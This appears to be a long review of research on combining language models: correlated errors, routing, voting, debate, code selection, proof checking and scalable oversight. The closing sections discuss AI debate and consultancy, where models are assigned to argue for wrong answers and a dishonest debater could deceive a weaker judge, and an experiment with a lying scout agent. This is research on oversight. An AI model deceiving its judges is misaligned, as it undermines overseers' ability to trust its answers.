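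The science questions show how much the form of a question matters. Chen removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked 18 models to answer in their own words. Five models then judged each answer against the reference answer by majority vote, with no judge grading its own answers. Every model failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, whereas at least one model had answered each of these questions correctly in multiple-choice form. Among the 11 models that took part in both runs, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

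Chen concludes that the open format causes co-failure, whatever the subject. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The number of co-failures falls to 3 if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 19 if all judges must approve. The multiple-choice run also had 52 models, and a larger pool is more likely to include a model that answers correctly. But many of the hardest questions dropped out because at least one model gave no usable answer, so the true free-response co-failure rate may be higher.

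Guessing probably explains part of the difference. If 16 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is 1%. Among 52 models, at least one will almost always pick the right option, even on a question that none of them can solve. A perfect selector's score includes these lucky guesses. On the multiple-choice science questions, the best model scored 84.6% and at least one model was right every time, so the largest possible gain was 15.4 points. No real system could obtain the part of this gain that comes from guessing, because a correct guess comes with no better reasons than a wrong one.

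### When the wrong answers match

For escalation, two models failing on the same question is harmful only when they give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. One of their two datasets covered 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. The other covered 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

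When two models both answered a four-option question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the other set they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models matched more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. Under the fitted equation for the four-option questions, two models of average accuracy from different companies match on 60% of their shared errors, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate match on about 74%.

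Better models can still produce fewer undetected errors overall. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. Checking for disagreement would miss the error on 12% of all questions. If two stronger models are both wrong on 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 74% of those, the check would miss the error on only 3.7% of all questions. It misses a larger share of the stronger pair's joint failures, but fewer errors overall because the two models are both wrong on fewer questions.

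Faulty answer keys may account for some of the trend. If 3 of 100 questions have a wrong key, they make up a small part of the errors of a model that misses 40 questions, but a third of the errors of one that misses nine. Good models will agree on these questions because they all give the right answer. The models in the study, such as Llama 3.1, are also old now, and all the questions were multiple choice.

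*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 legal questions with four options each. Gemini scored highest, at 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. By Chen's identity, a perfect selector could therefore have gained 7.9 points over Gemini, but the majority vote scored 6.2 points below it.

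Manrique and colleagues attribute the loss to shared misconceptions, since models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They conclude that the models collectively produce the correct answers, but that no method of combining their responses can identify those answers without an answer key.

Their data don't support either half of that conclusion very well. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions, so the 98.4% cannot show that some model knew the answer. They also tested only one method, an equal vote among models whose accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The vote scored almost 10 points higher than the average member, but weak members could have outvoted Gemini often enough to explain much of the loss. A vote among the four best models, which scored between 85.6% and 90.5%,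 might have produced a different result.

Only five questions were missed by all 15 models, and several were poor tests of legal knowledge. One referred to a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a specific answer instead. So at least some shared failures come from the questions, and a more capable model or a more diverse group would not necessarily prevent them.

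Users can't distinguish these cases by looking at the answers. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for people who oversee AI systems, warns that "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration". It recommends treating unanimous answers to ambiguous or unfamiliar questions as a possible warning sign. That is sensible when a mistake would have serious consequences, but unanimous answers are usually right. On the legal benchmark, all 15 models were correct on 95 questions and all wrong on five.

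### Forecasts and rankings

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively a single forecaster with some noise.

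The correlation is less striking than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, so they correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose half of the events happen and two forecasters state random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to both errors, and each forecast adds 1/12 of its own. The correlation is then

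(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two forecasters who know nothing and never communicate would therefore score almost as high as the three models. By the formula for correlated estimates, a correlation of 0.77 does mean that averaging three forecasts lowers the error variance by only about 15%. But some of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of events. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Averaging can't remove an error that all the models make in the same direction.

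Models can agree closely and still differ enough that combining them helps. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap*, five models ranked the sentences of web articles by how likely readers were to highlight them. The models agreed with one another several times more than human readers did on the same material. Even so, the average of the five rankings, with a small preference for early sentences, scored 0.363 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.348 for the best single model. The advantage was about the same in a second test on 217 new documents, with the analysis fixed in advance.

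They also report that four models without the best one still beat it by 0.021. But in that comparison they gave the best model the same preference for early sentences, which lowered its score. Without that preference, the best model trails the four by only about 0.01, and the paper gives no uncertainty interval for this gap. The larger result is enough to show that small differences between models can carry information. It concerns averages, though, where a combined ranking can differ from every member's ranking and the selection ceiling does not apply.

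### Several programs or one good one

Software engineers had a similar dispute long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system returns the output that most of them produce. This method would be very reliable if the programs failed independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had 27 programmers at two universities separately write software that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

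Programs can fail together even if their programmers share no habits or training, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If every input is equally hard, both fail on 0.01%. But if each program fails on 10% of a difficult tenth of the inputs and never on the rest, both fail on 0.1%, ten times as often. The same applies to language models, so correlated errors alone don't prove that the models reason alike.

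In 1997, Les Hatton compared developing several versions of a program with developing one good version. A team with a fixed budget could pay for three ordinary programs or spend everything on making one program better, which is close to the choice between combining models and using the strongest. According to Ron and colleagues, Hatton concluded that several versions can still bring worthwhile gains in reliability even though their failures are not independent. Knight and Leveson's result had refuted the assumption of independence without showing that voting was useless.

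Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They used the original specification with 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 programs, and kept the 48 that passed 200 initial tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle through all three, but a much smaller circle can contain the points when they lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in different languages.

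Majority voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. But the single-program average is a misleading baseline, because one very poor program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of it. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, so no vote could improve on the best single program.

But a developer wouldn't have known which programs were perfect, since all 48 had passed the same initial tests. A program chosen at random had a 56% chance of never failing, while a random group of three had a 68% chance. In this experiment, voting therefore offered some protection against choosing a faulty program but little against the shared mistake, since the groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each and none failed on more than 419 inputs.

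Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 12 models to write programs for 224 contest problems. Groups of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. For groups of three, the share was 43%. The researchers also inspected the faulty code and found that programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying mistake.

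Mixing models made the failures less alike. Groups of five programs written by more than one model achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. But the single-model groups were still more reliable overall, at 0.94 compared with 0.91. This is probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening, so they supplied a larger share of the single-model groups. Those programs were better to begin with, so combining them could add less.

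Nogueira and colleagues report that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways, which seems to contradict the rise in matching errors that Kim and colleagues found. Nogueira's measure of overlap is 0 when two programs share as many failed tests as chance predicts. With ten ordinary tests per problem, it is 3 when the programs fail exactly the same tests. The average was 2.04. Two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40 together, while GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model, scored 0.80 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

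However, the measure also falls when one program is much better than the other. Suppose one program fails one test and another fails five, including that one. The overlap score is only 1, although the weaker program fails wherever the better one does and could never correct it. Among programs that passed the screening, 80% of GPT-OSS's and 45% of Gemini's were fully correct, so a low score for this pair partly reflects their unequal quality. The two studies also measure different things, since as models improve, their failures can fall on different tests more often while they still choose the same wrong option when they fail together.

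## Whether disagreements are resolved correctly

When models fail on different questions, at least one of them often has the right answer, but the system still has to select it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested debates between copies of the same model. With Ministral-3-8B, at least one agent gave the right answer on 53.0% of the hard mathematics problems tested, but the group's final answer was right on only 20.7%. Across the models in the study, this gap tended to be largest where agents most readily adopted the group's most common answer.

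### Where right answers get lost

An identity from *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) shows what determines the size of the loss. For a system that returns one member's answer, it becomes

oracle accuracy − accuracy of the system = *D* × *e*,

where *D* is the share of questions that some members get right and others get wrong, and *e* is the share of those questions on which the system picks a wrong answer. If all members are right or all are wrong, it makes no difference which one the system picks.

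In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, exactly one of models A and B is right on 180. If the system picks the wrong model on 30 of these, it scores 91% instead of 94%. Always picking A already gets 110 of the 180 right, so the system must pick correctly more than 61% of the time to beat A. If A were right on 160 of the 180, that threshold would be about 89%. It is therefore hard to benefit from a weak second model, even if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong.

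The right answer can also be missing from every attempt. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models attempt 150 competition mathematics problems 16 times each. On average, a majority vote over one model's attempts was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 attempts was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the attempts only 43% of the time. Choosing better among the attempts could therefore correct fewer than half of the vote's errors, and correcting the rest would require a new answer.

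### Choosing a model from the question alone

A router has the least information because it picks a model before any model has answered. Chen tested four routers with 15 models on the mix of four easier benchmarks. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 92.3% and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%, so a router could improve on the best model by at most 4.4 points.

The first router learned from the words and subject area of each question. On questions outside its training data it scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. This was about 9% of the possible gain, with an uncertainty interval from −67% to +50%, so the router may well have gained nothing. The second and third routers, which were also learned but more powerful, scored below the best single model, one of them by more than the whole possible gain. For the fourth, Chen gave GPT-5-mini each question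 and a short description of every model's strengths. It chose the best single model every time, so its score was the same as that model's.

Chen concludes that the text of a question is little help in predicting which model will be right when strong models disagree. The text shows the question's topic and something about its difficulty, but a difficult question is usually difficult for every model. The text doesn't show which model will make a mistake partway through a calculation. To beat the best model, a router has to recognise a group of questions on which another model is right more often. If model A is right more often than model B in every group the router can recognise, always choosing A is the best policy, and GPT-5-mini's choices were sensible.

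Part of the possible gain also comes from luck, as when models guess on multiple-choice questions. If two models each independently solve a problem in half of their runs, at least one will be right 75% of the time, but no router can do better than 50%.

These results don't rule out routing in general. The benchmarks were easy, and most of the models were generalists. A router should do better when its members have clear specialities, such as coding and mathematics, because it can then choose by topic. Chen did not train a router on the science questions, where the possible gain was over 15 points.

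### Votes and confidence

A majority vote uses the answers themselves, but it can never select a correct answer that only a minority of models gave. When a wrong answer is likelier than the right one, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Condorcet showed this for two options, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) extends the proof to questions with more. Choosing the answer most similar to the others has much the same weakness. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), where models reconstructed source code from compiled programs, this method closed only 14% and 15% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one in two of the four settings.

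*Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) found that in debates among three different models, the minority was right in about one in four disagreements. Always reversing the majority would therefore be worse than following it, since the majority is right more often. A system has to identify the cases in which the minority is right without overturning correct majority answers.

Models' confidence can help resolve disagreements if it is accurate. Suppose two models answer "yes" to a two-option question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and a third answers "no" with an 85% chance. If their errors are independent, the odds for "yes" are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the odds for "no" are 0.85/0.15 = 5.7, so the system should choose "no". But models often overestimate their chances. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, the best single model was right only about 65% of the time when its estimated probability was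 between 80% and 90%. If the third model is equally overconfident, the odds for "no" are only 0.65/0.35 = 1.9, which is below 2.25, so the system should choose "yes".

The consistency of a model's repeated answers can be a better guide to whether it is right than its stated confidence. ModelSwitch uses this signal. For GPT-5-nano, Chen found that agreement among five repeated answers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90.

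The trained selector in *Learning to Trust the Crowd* combines such signals with the similarity of the answers. One version scored 59.1% with all of these inputs and 54.0% without the similarity measures, compared with 55.6% for the best single model. So this selector benefited from the pattern of agreement, which a router that sees only the question cannot use. The result needs replication, because the study used three small models and 200 test questions per benchmark. It also describes two of the three models as a minority in one case, which appears to be an error.

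He trained a similar program on records of debates. When it overruled the majority, it was right 81.2% of the time, and it improved accuracy on all six benchmarks. A language model acting as judge accepted more correct minority answers, but it overruled so many correct majorities that accuracy fell. The trained programs have an advantage because they learned from examples with known answers how often each kind of dissent is right. It is uncertain how well that knowledge would transfer to new models or subjects.

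### Reading the arguments

An adjudicator that reads the models' reasoning can side with one model against many, provided that it can tell good reasoning from bad. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a distinction from earlier research on groups between questions whose answers can be shown to be right, as in a proof, and questions of judgment. On the first kind, one correct member may persuade everyone, while on the second, the majority tends to win whether or not it is right. Whether a team won a match is close to the first kind, and whether a government kept a vaguely worded promise is close to the second.

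Agents in a debate often fail to recognise the better argument, even on questions with a known answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared the final decisions of three debating agents with their opening vote. Debate raised accuracy by about one point with Qwen and Gemma models but produced no clear gain with Llama. As in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, debate also made unanimous wrong answers more common, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with agents that reflected instead. A separate judge can read the arguments without joining the consensus, but a judge weaker than the debaters may be unable to follow them.

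### When each agent knows something different

In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone in the group knows favour the wrong option, and each member privately knows something that favours the right one. Suppose four buyers are choosing between two flats. They all know the same three advantages of flat A, and each knows a different advantage of flat B. Each buyer alone counts three advantages for A and one for B, but together they would count three for A and four for B.

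Psychologists designed these tasks to study human groups. A 2012 analysis of many such studies, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that groups talked much more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew. They were also much less likely to find the right solution than groups whose members all had the full information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports consistent failures among language models too, and provides 65 hidden-profile tasks for testing them.

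Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents, all running the same model, discussed a hiring, investment or property decision with two options and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the right option received a majority about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 and 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

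The lower scores may not be as far below chance as they look. If four agents voted at random and independently, the right option would get at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. If they guessed but always voted together, the figure would be 50%. Still, the members of each weaker-model group together had all the information they needed, and the groups mostly failed to use it.

The Mythos 5 groups can't have succeeded simply because their members' errors cancelled out. Each member's own evidence favoured the wrong option, so a vote without discussion would usually have failed. The agents had to mention their private facts, and the others had to give those facts enough weight to change their minds. The test therefore shows that a group can benefit when its members have read different things, but it doesn't show whether mixing different models would help.

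The large difference between models supports the capability view. However, the other models could make the decision itself, since they too came close to 100% when one agent had all the facts. They were much worse at sharing evidence and responding to it, so a model's accuracy when working alone may be a poor guide to how well it resolves disagreements in a group. The experiment covers only Anthropic's own models, and Mythos 5 may differ from the others in more than general capability.

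Following dissenters more readily would not be enough, because some dissenters are wrong. In another of the company's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could detect the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting would worsen results in this experiment while improving them in the other. Since Mythos 5 did well in both, its success in groups probably reflects better judgment about evidence rather than more trust in dissenters.

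The best remedy in these tasks is to give one agent all the facts. This is easy when the facts are in documents, but much harder when each model learned different facts in training. Nobody can simply copy those facts from one model to another, so the models have to exchange them through their answers.

### Irrelevant messages did better than a real debate

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a harder hidden-profile test with a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. Five copies of the model chose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a decoy, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right candidate. As in the earlier MMLU-Pro experiment, the researcher also ran a placebo debate with messages about a different item.

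| Method | Right choice |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Random guess | 25.0% |
| Debate with placebo messages | 24.8% |
| Real debate | 18.2% |
| Vote of five separate agents | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 separate answers | 1.0% |

The placebo scored higher than the real debate, probably because its irrelevant messages disrupted a shared mistake that the real messages reinforced. In the first round, 79% of the answers named the decoy. When an agent and all four of its peers had named the decoy, the agent abandoned it only 4% of the time in the real debate but 63% of the time with the placebo. The placebo messages were probably not informative, since they left the agents at about the level of guessing. The two conditions also differed in length, with the placebo debate using 48% more tokens.

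The agents rarely supplied the evidence that could have changed the outcome. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of the items. The content of the real messages therefore helped little, as on the MMLU-Pro questions.

Increasing the vote from five answers to 30 added computation but no evidence, and it made the result worse because each agent was more likely to pick the decoy than the right candidate. The debate did much better than the 30-answer vote while using only slightly more tokens, but it still did worse than guessing. Together with Anthropic's results, this suggests that only some models can take advantage of evidence divided among a group.

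### When a new answer should replace the first

Reconsidering a first answer can correct errors or introduce them, as discussion can. Ma and Zhang call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. They collected eight new responses to each question and replaced the original vote only if a minimum number of the new responses agreed on a different answer.

Eight more attempts by the same model hardly ever changed the result of the vote. When the vote was wrong and the rule required five matching responses, the new attempts supported the same wrong answer 31% of the time, were too scattered to meet the rule 60% of the time, and replaced the wrong answer 4.5% of the time.

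Responses from a more accurate second model corrected many more wrong answers, but the second model was usually more accurate on its own. Eight answers from Qwen3-30B raised the weakest model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%, but a vote over those eight answers alone scored 84.0%, so the weakest model's 16 answers added nothing. When Qwen3-30B corrected gpt-oss-20b, the combination of the two strongest models scored at best 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone (uncertainty interval −0.7 to +4.4). This result fits the earlier finding that mixing works best among similar models, but it is too uncertain to confirm it.

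In *Agreement Before Diversity*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for deciding when a group of models may overrule a trusted model. The trusted model answers three times. If all three answers match, the system returns the first one. Otherwise, four models from other families also answer, and another model reads their answers and the trusted model's first answer before writing the final one. The group therefore can't replace an answer that the trusted model gives all three times, even if that answer is wrong.

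The effect of this gate, compared with always using the group's answer, is

*q*(*a* − *b*),

where *q* is the share of questions on which the gate keeps the trusted model's answer, *a* is that model's accuracy on those questions, and *b* is the accuracy that the group's answer would have had on them. On the other questions the two systems give the same answer, so they can't differ in accuracy. The gate helps only if the trusted model is more accurate than the group on the questions it protects.

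On 180 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, the gate kept the trusted model's answer on 132. Using the group on these questions too would have corrected eight answers but made 13 correct ones wrong. The gate therefore gave the system five more correct answers, or 2.8 percentage points, than always using the group. The system scored 75.0%, compared with 72.8% for a vote over nine answers from the trusted model. On the 48 questions the gate sent to the group, the system got 11 more right than the trusted model had on its first attempt.

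A result from five questions could be due to chance, but a second test gives stronger support. When the researchers replaced the trusted model with one of the others, the gate protected 71 answers. The group would have made 12 of them wrong and corrected none. A model that writes a new answer can therefore make correct answers wrong.

The gate kept the trusted model's answer on only three of the 175 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, with no effect on the score. It compared programs as text, and two separately written programs are almost never identical even when they do the same thing. The system scored 59.4%, against 52.6% for a vote over nine programs. However, that vote also required identical text, so it was probably little better than a single run, and the lead is weak evidence that the mixed group beats a good way of using the same computation.

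To measure the effect of mixing models, Li, Guo and colleagues compared five proposals from different models with five from the trusted model, using the same model to write the final answer. Mixing raised the score by 3.43 points on programming and lowered it by 2.22 points on science. They suggest that different models add useful alternatives in programming but aren't inherently better on questions with a few fixed options. The science result is also consistent with the 13 correct answers that the mixed group would have changed to wrong ones.

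These differences amount to six programming tasks and four science questions, so either could be due to chance. Mixing models also changes both the diversity and the quality of the proposals. If the other four models were better than the trusted one at programming and worse at science, capability would explain the pattern as well as diversity does.

### Running the programs

A test can select a correct answer that only one model gave, because its result doesn't depend on how many models agree. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to compute the answer to a mathematics problem. When the rule required six programs to agree, it corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 questions and made no correct answers wrong. These corrections didn't require a different or stronger model. In a small comparison on gpt-oss-20b, running the programs improved accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model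 to predict their outputs changed no answers. The gain came from only five distinct questions, but it suggests that running the programs helped in a way that more reasoning did not.

For programming tasks, running tests is a more direct way to choose between candidate answers, if the tests are good. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) compared two kinds of tests for choosing among five candidate programs on LiveCodeBench. In about 12% of cases, the first program was wrong and another was right. Selecting with the public tests that come with each problem raised accuracy by 8.1 points, while using tests written by a model raised it by 2.7.

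The public tests classified 93% of the candidates correctly, but the generated tests only 53%. No tests were generated in 23% of the cases, and at least one candidate passed the generated tests in only 36%. Otherwise, the system kept the first program, which limited both the harm and the benefit. A test written by a model still depends partly on that model's interpretation of the problem, so it can repeat the misinterpretation that produced the faulty program.

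*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) found that generated tests for industrial controller software often fail correct programs. Of 138 sets of generated tests that ran reliably, only 75 fully accepted a correct reference program. In 28 of the 69 cases where selection missed a correct program, a faulty candidate had scored better on the generated tests. In most of the rest, the candidates tied, the tests failed to run properly, or there was no usable set of tests.

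Reliability also depends on how well the test results are used. CodeT, an established method, favours programs that pass many generated tests and behave like many other candidates. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), CodeT scored 54.7% on BigCodeBench, while the best possible choice from the same test results would have scored 61.7%. The remaining errors occurred either because right and wrong programs behaved identically on every test or because no candidate was right.

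Disagreement can help a system find a test that separates the candidates. Suppose two programs compute the median of a list. They agree on every list with an odd number of entries, but on 1, 2, 3, 4 one returns 2 and the other 2.5. An adjudicator that sees this input only has to decide what the median of four numbers should be. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) describes S*, a method that groups programs by their outputs, generates inputs on which the groups differ and has a language model judge the results. S* can still choose the wrong program if that model is mistaken about the correct output.

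### Checking a proof

Proof checkers are the most rigorous way to settle disagreements, but they work only for questions that can be stated formally. Lean, the most common one in this research, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a method in which one model proposes several answers and another translates the problem and each answer into a formal statement. A third model tries to prove the statements, and Lean checks the proofs. The method can select an answer with a valid proof even if every other attempt gave a different answer.

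Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. Suppose the problem is to find the smallest number with some property, and the translation omits "smallest". Both 12 and 24 might then have valid proofs. If the original problem has only one answer, proofs of two different answers show that the translation is wrong. Testing several candidates can therefore expose an error that testing only the most popular one would miss.

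In practice, the main obstacle is that models often fail to find a proof. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) considers proofs impractical for choosing answers because a single attempt succeeds too rarely. It instead returns the solver's highest-ranked answer whose formal statement Lean accepts as well formed. This weaker check can remove some badly posed answers, but it can't show that the returned answer is right, because a false statement can also be well formed. *JURY-RL* (2026) keeps the full proof check and adds a model that compares the formal statement with the original. It uses the result to train models, where a missing proof matters less than it would to a user waiting for an answer.

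### Asking a person

Many disagreements cannot be settled by a test or proof. In these cases, a person can look for evidence that none of the models had, for example by reading the contract a question refers to or calling the supplier. The person can then find the correct answer even if only a minority of the models gave it, or none did, as long as the system sends them the question.

A person who only reads the models' answers has much less of an advantage. If three answers are equally fluent and the reader doesn't know the subject, they will probably choose the majority's answer, which a vote would have chosen anyway. At five minutes each, the 200 disputed questions in the earlier example would also take a person almost 17 hours to check, so a developer may have to send on only those where a mistake would be serious.

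## When the judge is weaker than the models it judges

A judge that can solve a problem itself can often tell which model is right, but this doesn't work when the models know more than any available judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls the task of supervising such models scalable oversight. The task is pressing because developers train models on judges' ratings. If a judge can't distinguish a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training rewards both equally.

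A weak judge also leaves fewer explanations for an improvement. Suppose a judge gets 60% of questions right alone and 85% after hearing from stronger models. The judge's own capability can't account for the extra 25 points. The models' disagreement may have exposed errors, or the judge may have believed a strong model, which requires no disagreement. In Bowman and colleagues' experiments, people who chatted with one unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone or people working without it.

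### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed helping the judge by having two equally capable models argue. Both models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and both models train by playing it repeatedly.

The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a model that lies will usually lose, so training should teach both models to be honest. Irving and colleagues stress that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds for a given kind of question and judge.

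Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge could catch a stronger model in a lie. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes up to a million. Bob asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to her total, at least one must be false, and Bob picks that half. After about 20 steps, they are disputing a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. The judge never counts the primes itself, but it can rely on the result because Bob had an incentive to find the false step.

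Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with ideal players, a judge that can make only quick checks could decide any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in games of limited length. In their proof, the honest player may have to do an impossibly long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest player needs only a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest player with vastly more computation. Neither proof shows that real models play well or that real judges check the last step correctly.

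Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. The honest player usually won, but the experiment doesn't show how much having an opponent helped, because an honest player choosing all six pixels might have done even better.

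### One strong model without an opponent

Researchers use a control called consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023, to separate the effect of opposition from the effect of access to a strong model. One strong model argues for an answer, and the judge questions it before deciding. Researchers usually tell that model to defend the right answer in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half.

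The benefit of access to a strong model is the judge's accuracy under consultancy minus its unaided accuracy. The additional benefit of opposition is the judge's accuracy under debate minus its accuracy under consultancy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes this second comparison as the common method of the earlier debate experiments.

The usual consultancy is easy to beat, however, because researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time. If a strong model would choose the right answer 90% of the time, a judge who always believed it would be right 90% of the time when it chose freely, but only 50% of the time when its answers were assigned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. But the model in that situation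 normally chooses its own answer. Some experiments therefore use open consultancy, in which the consultant decides which answer to argue for.

A debate also shows the judge a case for each answer, which may help even if neither debater refutes the other. In double consultancy, the judge reads two arguments that the models wrote independently. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), this was the strongest baseline in one earlier study.

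In many of these experiments, the two debaters are copies of one model. Irving and colleagues suggested this because a stronger debater might tell lies that a weaker one couldn't refute. When researchers also assign the sides, the copies disagree on every question, so their disagreement can't show which answers are doubtful. The disagreement also doesn't come from different training, so a gain over consultancy is evidence that opposition helps, but not that mixing different models does.

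### Debates about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension data set. Each question had two possible answers. Only the debaters could read the story, but a tool showed the judge which of their quotations were genuine. In the main test, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds. The judges were language models and 21 trained people.

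| | Model as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Access to a consultant raised the model judge's accuracy by 6 points, and adding an opponent raised it by another 22. For human judges, the gains were 18 and 10 points. Longer transcripts can't explain debate's lead over consultancy, because Khan and colleagues limited both kinds to 900 words. In consultancy, judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the important quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer, whereas an opponent in a debate has a reason to supply them.

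The judge in this test was at a disadvantage because it couldn't read the story, not because it was less capable. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate gave the judge only part of the benefit of reading it. As in the hidden-profile tasks, giving one agent all the facts worked better than having several agents argue about them.

### When the judge can see the whole question

A possible objection to this result is that debate works only when there is something to quote. Khan and colleagues accept that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

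*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

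Debate beat the usual consultancy on every task, though Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy was probably a weak baseline. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, but it did not beat a judge who could read the article. On the other tasks, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than by answering directly. These results support the objection that debate had mostly been a way of passing hidden text to the judge.

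In another setup, the strong model chose its own answer. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. In open debate, an opponent argued against the chosen answer. The judge then accepted right answers slightly less often and rejected wrong ones much more often.

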